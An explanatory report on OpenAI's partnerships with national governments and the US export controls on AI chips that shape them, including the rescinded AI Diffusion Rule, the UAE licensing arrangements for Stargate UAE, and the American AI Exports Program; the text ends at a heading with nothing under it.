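# OpenAI for Countries and US AI export policy

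## What is OpenAI for Countries, and what did the end of the AI Diffusion Rule change for it?

OpenAI for Countries is an initiative by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to build data centers and supply AI services in partnership with national governments. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, the data center project it had announced with SoftBank and Oracle that January. AI data centers need large numbers of specialized chips, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones, including chips made abroad with American technology. What OpenAI can promise a foreign government therefore depends in part on US Commerce Department rules.

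Those rules were changing when OpenAI made its offer. In its last week, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and exporters were to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, when it also introduced new controls on data centers abroad.

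### The offer of May 2025

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it would help each partner country build data center capacity within its borders, so that the country's data stayed under its own sovereignty. It would provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture and intended for health care, education and public services. It would also keep developing security controls for its models, including the physical security of the data centers, and help raise a national start-up fund from local money and OpenAI's.

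OpenAI was much vaguer about what partner countries would contribute. They "would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project", so some of their money would go to infrastructure abroad. OpenAI named no price or minimum investment and did not explain how it and the partner government would split the cost of a data center. It aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in a first phase.

All of this was to happen "in coordination with the US government". OpenAI did not define the phrase, name an agency or approval step, or mention export licenses. It came closest to explaining the phrase when it said that close partnership with the US government is the best way to advance "democratic AI". By this it means AI that leaves people free to choose how they use it, that governments cannot use to amass control, and that companies sell in a free market. At least some coordination is compulsory,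 because nobody can lawfully ship the chips without complying with US export law.

### How the United States controls the export of an AI chip

Congress gave the president power over such exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the president exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, sets out the chain of authority. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods and technology need a license. An exporter of AI servers has to work through roughly these questions:

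1. **What is the item?** The EAR include a list of controlled items, each with a code. The code for the most powerful AI chips covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800. A related code covers servers that contain such chips.
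2. **Where is it going?** The EAR sort countries into groups. Group A:5 gets the most favorable treatment and the D groups face extra restrictions. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.
3. **Who will receive it, and for what?** A company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese for these purposes. Some uses need a license whatever the destination.
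4. **Does a license exception apply?** An exception allows a whole class of exports without individual permission, usually on conditions. Without one, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case.

The controls also apply after a chip's first sale. Sending it on to another country counts as a "reexport", and transferring it to someone else in the same country can need permission too. A server that a manufacturer assembles in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia can fall under the EAR even if it never enters the United States.

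### What the Diffusion Rule required

Before 2025, the license requirements for advanced chips covered China and other countries in the D groups, as well as companies with Chinese parents anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. The word "tier" does not appear in the rule, but it is widely used elsewhere, including in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and is accurate enough.

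The top tier held 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Norway and Taiwan. BIS chose them because they had safeguards against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers) and because it expected their firms to use AI in ways that served common interests. A company headquartered in one of these countries or the United States could receive chips there without an individual license if it certified that it would not pass them on or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. For the bottom tier, the D:5 countries and Macau, BIS would continue to presume denial of license applications.

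Every other country fell in the middle tier, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil. A buyer there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a license exception. Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse after that. A government could get its country's limit raised by up to 100 percent by giving Washington security assurances.

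A company could also avoid the country cap by becoming a "national validated end user", which required a security review for each country where it wanted to operate. It then had its own ceiling in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these ceilings to keep the clusters about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

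American companies had an easier path. BIS would presume approval when the end user had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies, and such a company could apply to become a "universal validated end user", with one authorization to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. In exchange it accepted limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25 percent of its total outside the United States and the 18 allies;
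- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group;
- for a US company, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and cannot work without, which export law had not covered before. A developer would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and BIS would have presumed denial for most destinations. An exception would have let companies from the United States and the 18 allies hold such weights in most of the world if they met BIS's security standards. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models weaker than the best published one. The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface.

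### What the rule would have meant for OpenAI's plans

The rule would have prohibited little of the May 2025 offer outright. OpenAI could have provided a ChatGPT adapted to a country's language over the internet. It could also have stored the model's weights in a secure facility that it ran itself in a middle-tier country, but giving them to the government there would have required a license that BIS would presumptively have denied.

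Large projects were harder to fit under the rule. Under the 25 percent limit, a company needed three chips in the United States or allied countries for every one it placed elsewhere. A company that used its full 7 percent allowance in each of three middle-tier countries would have had 4 percent left for a fourth. If all ten of OpenAI's first projects had gone to such countries, they could have averaged at most 2.5 percent of the company's computing power each. Projects in Norway or the United Kingdom were exempt from those two limits and counted only toward the 50 percent that a US company could hold abroad. Because the limits were shares of a company's total computing power, a large enough build-out in Texas would have made room for large projects overseas.

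Ownership mattered as much, because the percentages applied to whoever owned the chips, and BIS required a separate authorization for the operator if that was a different company. If a partner such as Oracle owned the servers, the percentages applied to the partner's worldwide total. If a local company or a ministry owned them, the project had to rely on the country cap or on national validated status. Since OpenAI offered to help countries build their own capacity, ownership could have become an awkward question in many negotiations.

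A validated company also needed special permission to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a middle-tier country. Without it, the company could still run such a model there and adapt it with additional training of up to a quarter of the original operations. It also had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center. OpenAI could therefore have used a national data center in the middle tier to serve and customize its models, but it would have had to train its next one elsewhere.

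### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

Accounts of the rule's end often merge three separate decisions. The first came on 13 May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The press release did not itself rescind the rule; BIS wrote that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and a replacement later. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, effective that day. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported the rescission as done, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

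In practice, the percentages, the country caps and the control on model weights immediately stopped mattering for OpenAI. A US company could again build without a license in any country that had not needed one before 2025, but this relied on a press release. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, apparently to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework". It withdrew that text on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

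Two months later, GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy covered every regulated company and Commerce was acting as if the Diffusion Rule were already gone. GAO's decision had no visible effect on enforcement, and at the end of that month BIS was still describing non-enforcement as its policy.

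BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters still need a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. This requirement dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new section of the EAR, alongside the worldwide license requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters wondered whether the older one had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this confusion step by step. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives the Singapore, Malaysian or Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company as the typical case. The guidance did not affect OpenAI's own purchases. BIS also told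 legitimate data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had.

The third decision did repeal most of the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, with public comments to follow. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as an executive order requires, but does not mean systems smarter than all humans. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) openly states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule for BIS to issue. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

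The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that some of the Diffusion Rule survives, including its worldwide reach over chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Two kinds of new controls matter for data centers abroad.

One concerns remote access, since a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from a data center in a third country. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. That is the computing power of only about 760 H100s, and data centers that operate as one network count together. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control also applies if the data center takes on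 such customers after the chips arrive, and operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

The other concerns destinations. The rule restored the older license requirements for the D groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as carrying a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. For these five, however, exporters don't need a license to send chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States, as long as they report the transaction. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI has its best-known foreign project, has separate arrangements. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, they have included a license exception for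 the Abu Dhabi company G42 since July 2026.

### One shipment under three sets of rules

Suppose a US company sends identical large orders of AI servers to two data centers it owns, one in Norway and one in Malaysia, and has no Chinese customers at either.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule as written | After 13 May 2025 | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | No individual license; the company certifies its compliance to BIS | No license | No license |
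| Malaysia | A license, with approval presumed, or universal validated status with the 7, 25 and 50 percent limits | No license, because BIS does not enforce the requirement | License requirement for the country, but the US company is exempt if the exporter reports the shipment |

The rules for Norway hardly change. Malaysia goes from a quota to no control and then to a license requirement that American owners can avoid. A Malaysian company that owned the servers would have had to draw on the country cap or seek national validated status under the Diffusion Rule. It would have needed no license after May 2025, but would need one now. OpenAI for Countries could produce either ownership arrangement. A third possibility is that a local partner owns the servers and OpenAI rents them. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering US "ultimate consignees or end users", so a US tenant might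 qualify, but a cautious exporter would probably want BIS to confirm that before shipping.

### The argument over the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration mainly argued that the rule would help prevent diversion. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, and it reasoned that companies could evade a control on China alone as long as chips moved freely everywhere else. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see who was buying and attach security conditions to the largest orders. BIS considered model weights an even greater risk because a thief needs to copy them only once.

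Diversion explains only part of the rule. The 50 percent limit makes more sense as a way to keep most of the computing power of American companies in the United States, because a server in Norway counted toward it exactly as one in Malaysia did, even though BIS itself regarded Norway as safe. BIS argued that national security requires American leadership in AI, but it also accepted that US developers may need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and it set the percentages as a compromise between these two concerns.

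In May 2025 the Trump administration objected, through BIS, that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The paperwork complaint looks weak against the rule's own estimate of 800 additional submissions, but it is stronger if the burden includes the caps themselves and a six-month notice before each new data center. The diplomatic complaint is easy to believe, because only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies. Poland, a NATO member, was left off and faced the same default cap as countries with no American alliance.

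By November 2026 the administration had accepted much of the diversion argument. It now requires licenses for five named countries because of diversion, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Five governments have reason to take offense at this, compared with dozens before. For OpenAI, the larger change is in how American companies are treated. The Diffusion Rule limited how much of their computing power they could place abroad. The November rule sets no such limit, and in the five listed countries it favors American-owned data centers over those that belong to the host country.

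## How does the United States license AI chips for OpenAI's data center in the Gulf?

Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the first project of OpenAI for Countries. Until July 2026, exporters needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips there. They no longer need one if the company receiving the chips and everyone who uses them are on a short list in the Export Administration Regulations. OpenAI's place on that list has no end date. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that is building the data center and probably owns the chips, will lose its place on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

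### The project in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI announced the project in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited the Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. It describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE was also to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

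In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. OpenAI did not say how much. The White House said the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report from May 2025. Taken literally, that commitment means the UAE would fund at least a gigawatt of data centers in the United States for a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

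Stargate UAE is one fifth of a larger planned campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt, 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and operate with American companies. Commerce said the computing power there was for US "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, and for approved cloud providers. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centers, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

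There is no good evidence that the first 200 megawatts are running yet. The National (2025) reported that in December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, promised them for the third quarter of 2026. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gives a later target, as of June 2026, of the end of the year. Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November 2026, shows no computing power in operation and projects an opening in December, but its latest satellite image is a year old, so this is an estimate. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in early 2028.

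### Why the chips still needed a license

After BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it still enforced the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exporters needed a license to ship AI chips to Abu Dhabi because the UAE was in D:4, a group that BIS had drawn up to address missile technology concerns rather than AI.

The end of the Diffusion Rule still helped because it removed the country cap. The first license for G42 alone covered more computing power than the roughly 50,000 H100s the cap would have allowed by default.

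### From the framework to the first deliveries

The two governments announced their agreement on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would "facilitate" cooperation, including the 1-gigawatt data center, and the project would meet "robust US security standards". The text contains no list of the standards, commitment to grant licenses or number of chips. It leaves the details to a working group that the governments were to set up within 30 days. Reuters' unnamed sources provided the figure that circulated at the time, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

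Commerce announced a license six months later, on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips, 7 percent of the reported annual figure. Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not say what they were. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details remained open.

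A GB300 has somewhat more than twice the processing performance of an H100, so the license covered the equivalent of at least 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. By that estimate, the licensed chips would fill about a third of the first phase, or two thirds if Commerce was counting modules with two processors each. Not all of them were for OpenAI, because G42 (2025) said the approval would also support its work with Microsoft and several chipmakers. G42 therefore needed further permissions to finish even the first phase.

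The chips took another six months to arrive. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first batch had reached the country and more were on the way, but he did not say how many chips had come. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported his statement on 8 May.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced this arrangement with a general rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to the favored group A:5. BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips for the UAE by name, although it was not enforcing that requirement for other countries in A:5.

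Exporters can avoid it only if the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee") and all end users are on a new list of approved entities. Buyers and intermediaries do not have to be listed, so SoftBank, which is not listed, could pay for servers that G42 receives and OpenAI uses. The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for other sensitive goods, including data center security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras.

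| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI Group PBC, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | No | No |

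Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) cautions that this is only a statement of policy, so MGX's transactions still need licenses.

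The rule gives OpenAI about as much freedom as it could have asked for in the UAE. It sets no limit on the number of chips and does not require a new application for each expansion. But OpenAI still depends on G42's approval, because both the recipient and the users must be on the list. If G42's approval lapses, G42 will need a license for new chips even when OpenAI is the only user. OpenAI or Oracle could take delivery instead, but then an American company would probably own that part of the cluster, which is not the arrangement Epoch AI describes.

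BIS said that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If it applied that test here, selling a majority of the shares to Americans might not be enough while G42 is still run from Abu Dhabi.

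The rule's preamble links the deadline to G42's nationality, but the note in the regulation itself does not mention nationality. It ends the approval on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 could therefore restructure in time and still need BIS to publish an extension.

G42 seems to be taking the condition seriously. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks, and Bloomberg's sources said it had made no final decision. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, but a majority sale would put it under American control.

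### Why the government loosened the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US name for the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and reports that the Emirates reaffirmed their promise to match their data centers with investment in American ones. The rule itself adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States.

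The war seems to have given the Emiratis an opportunity as well as a record of aid to cite. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan approached the White House directly after the fighting began. Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he controls G42.

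Some members of Congress suspect another motive. A company linked to Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the July decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have committed misconduct. The timing justifies questions, but it doesn't show that the investment led to the decision, and the administration was also promoting chip exports to other countries.

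### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The United States has approved set quantities of chips for the UAE's neighbors instead of giving them a standing exemption. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, got the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, from October 2026, is for about 27,000 processors. A year after the Saudi approval, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 23 November 2026). Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate. As in the UAE, the terms favor American operators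 over the local company. Commerce did not name the US companies, so OpenAI could in principle seek a share.

### The security objections and the safeguards

The oldest worry about sending AI chips to the UAE is that they will be diverted to China. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. American intelligence also took an interest in the company, and the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* describes a former CIA operative who investigated G42's Chinese links and later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have cited fears that American AI technology could reach China through the UAE.

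Public law provides some protection against diversion. The July list does not override the EAR's restrictions on particular uses and users, and an exporter can break the law by proceeding while aware of a high probability of a violation. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. But most of the terms written for G42 are not public. Commerce has not published the conditions of the 2025 license. G42 says its chips operate under a "Regulated Technology Environment" that follows BIS guidelines, but outsiders have little more than the company's description to go on.

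Critics also worry that Chinese users could rent the computing power. The published safeguard against this is BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026. The two governments had also promised in May 2025 to strengthen "know your customer" checks. G42 is also testing a monitoring system, the "Common Operating Picture". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as tracking every workload cryptographically and giving American partners a real-time view. If it works as described, it would be a better safeguard than most data centers have. For now, the evidence consists of claims by G42, the embassy and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised the system to Congress. Helberg also called it "a voluntary framework", so it is unclear what would happen if G42 switched it off.

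OpenAI has made security commitments of its own, in a short paper on its approach to partner countries. OpenAI says there that it is working with US agencies, "including those overseeing export controls", which is more than it said about coordination when it launched the program. It makes three main promises:

- to protect its models with layers of physical, hardware and cryptographic security that grow stronger as the models do;
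- to let nobody reach its models or internal systems without its direct approval;
- to assess the risk of each new model before deploying it, since some may be too dangerous for certain locations.

The last is the most useful because it leaves OpenAI free to keep its strongest models out of Abu Dhabi. All three are public, but they are statements of intent. OpenAI names no outside auditor or minimum standard, and does not say which models it would hold back. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner in the war does not show that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

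These promises are also aimed at thieves and intruders, and do little about dependence on the host itself. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and the man who controls OpenAI's main local partner also runs national security policy. OpenAI's paper does not explain what the company would do if the government demanded access to data or used its tools for surveillance. The July rule does not fill this gap. It lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, buy AI chips without a license, subject only to the general end-use rules. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of AI that governments cannot use to amass control. The strongest check is probably the UAE's continuing need for new American chips, but the US government would have to be willing to withhold them from a military partner.

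The data center faces a risk of military attack, which export controls do not address. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location. Two unnamed sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The military partnership that BIS gave as a reason for easing the controls is also part of the reason the data center is a target.

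According to Reuters' sources, the first gigawatt will go ahead with added protection, but the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus over several locations. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review. Spreading out the campus would make it harder for Iran to knock out all of it, but would also give BIS more places to inspect.

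## What does the US program to export full-stack AI packages offer OpenAI?

The American AI Exports Program, since renamed the American SI Exports Program, offers OpenAI help from US diplomats, quicker handling of export license applications and referrals to federal lenders. It does not guarantee a license, a loan or a customer. The Commerce Department named the first selected packages on 16 November 2026. The next day, OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile and said the program supports it. The agreement covers training and advice but does not commit anyone to spending money.

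### Exports in the AI Action Plan

The program grew out of the AI Action Plan, a strategy the White House published in July 2025. One of the plan's goals is for other countries to adopt American AI models, hardware and technical standards (Brookings, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, 2026). Under the plan, the Commerce and State Departments were to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for American allies, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology. A full-stack package includes everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips to applications. The administration feared that countries that could not get such packages from American companies would turn to Chinese ones.

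The plan was much tougher on rivals. It called for the United States to deny adversaries advanced computing power and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also called for allies to adopt matching controls, so that their companies would not fill orders that American companies had to refuse.

The US can easily promote AI exports to Norway while restricting them to China, but combining the two policies is harder in countries that trade with both the US and China. Commerce announced the new controls on data centers abroad on the same day it named the packages (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A consortium selling to a Malaysian-owned data center could therefore have one part of Commerce promoting its package while another required a license for the chips.

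### From the executive order to the first 33 packages

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the program, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Commerce was to invite proposals from consortia of companies. Each proposal had to cover the full stack, comply with export controls, name target countries or regions, state who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal support requested. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee chaired by the Secretary of State, was to coordinate federal financing for the packages that Commerce selected.

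Commerce launched the program on 21 October 2025, 90 days later, but had not yet settled the rules. In a request for information published in the Federal Register that month, it asked the public 28 questions, including which countries should have priority and when foreign companies should be allowed to take part. It received 238 comments.

The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Commerce received 78 applications, according to the *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) from the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that promotes exports and runs the program. Officials said the number exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far below them, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

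ITA planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that, so the last decisions were due in September. Commerce instead named the first 33 consortia in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*). The list can grow because Commerce set no cap and lets rejected applicants revise and resubmit their proposals.

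### What a package must contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for this first round. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete package to one or more foreign markets. It does not need a buyer yet. The package must cover five layers, and the largest supplier of each layer, by value, must be a member of the consortium.

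| Layer | Who can be the main supplier |
|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking | A US company, unless Commerce makes an exception |
| 2. Data pipelines and labeling | Any company not based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern" such as China |
| 3. AI models | A company at least 51 percent owned and controlled by Americans, unless Commerce makes an exception |
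| 4. Security | Same as layer 2 |
| 5. Applications, such as software for schools or hospitals | Same as layer 2 |

Salesforce, the American business software company, built its package largely from its own products. Its cloud system provides the infrastructure, its Informatica software manages the data, and its AI agents run on its own models and those of other companies.

Commerce also wants at least 51 percent of the hardware's value to come from manufacturing in the United States, which could be difficult for servers built around chips from Taiwan. A package that meets this threshold gets a presumption in its favor on US content, but one that misses it can still be selected.

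The rules on China are stricter. No member, subcontractor or local partner can be based in a country of concern or controlled from one. Packages also can't include open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from such a country, which rules out DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. An open-weight model from a friendly country is allowed if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it.

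Each consortium has one "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with the government on the others' behalf. It must be an American company with no foreign parent and must have experience selling abroad. A company can join several consortia and play a different role in each.

Foreign companies can be members too, but they need an exception to be the main supplier of hardware or models. Commerce can grant one to a "national champion enterprise", and only for packages sold in that company's home country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, the French AI developer, which could supply the models in a package for France while American companies provide the rest. OpenAI would have little use for an exception for models, since it sells its own. The exception for hardware and infrastructure could be more useful, because OpenAI for Countries often needs a local company to build the data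 center. If that company also supplied the largest share of the infrastructure by value, the consortium would need Commerce to approve an exception.

### What selection brings

Commerce promises a selected package "one or more" of four benefits, and only when US officials consider them to be in the national interest:

- **Advocacy.** Officials can introduce the consortium to foreign governments and support its bid for a particular contract.
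- **Publicity.** The package goes on a public "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers, and the consortium may get to present it at official events.
- **Priority license review.** Export license applications connected to the package can move up the queue.
- **Priority referrals for financing.** Commerce can direct the consortium to federal lenders and insurers, which then apply their own rules.

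Commerce says that selection does not guarantee a license, financing or a sale. Selection also does not give a consortium exclusivity, so officials can support a competing package, or an American company outside the program, if they think that serves the national interest better.

The program's faster license review would help OpenAI in fewer cases than it would have under the AI Diffusion Rule, because American-owned data centers in most countries need no license and OpenAI has its own exemption in the UAE. It would help where licenses are still required, such as in Saudi Arabia and Qatar or for a locally owned data center in Indonesia. Selection for the program means officials review applications sooner, but by the same standard.

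Financing could matter more, because federal loans or guarantees could help partner governments pay for their data centers. Under the executive order, support could include loans and guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. The largest potential lender is the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances purchases of American exports. It has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

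*America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, however, calls the program's financial resources modest and "nowhere near enough to support industry expansion everywhere". Both descriptions can be right, because unused capacity is only a legal limit on what the bank may lend. Each project still has to meet the bank's lending standards, and OpenAI would be competing for the money with dozens of other packages.

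### A second route for single deals

Since 30 November 2026, companies have also been able to apply as an "on-demand" consortium. The Department of Commerce defines this as a team that forms in response to a specific export opportunity and covers only the layers the deal requires. A company could seek support for a data center without adding school software, or for a government chatbot without selling servers.

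This probably suits OpenAI for Countries better than the menu does. OpenAI negotiates with one government at a time, and its agreements range from a gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi to subscriptions for the people of Malta. The menu route is somewhat flexible because a customer can pick individual layers from a full-stack package, but the consortium must first show that it could deliver all five layers.

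### OpenAI's role and the agreement with Chile

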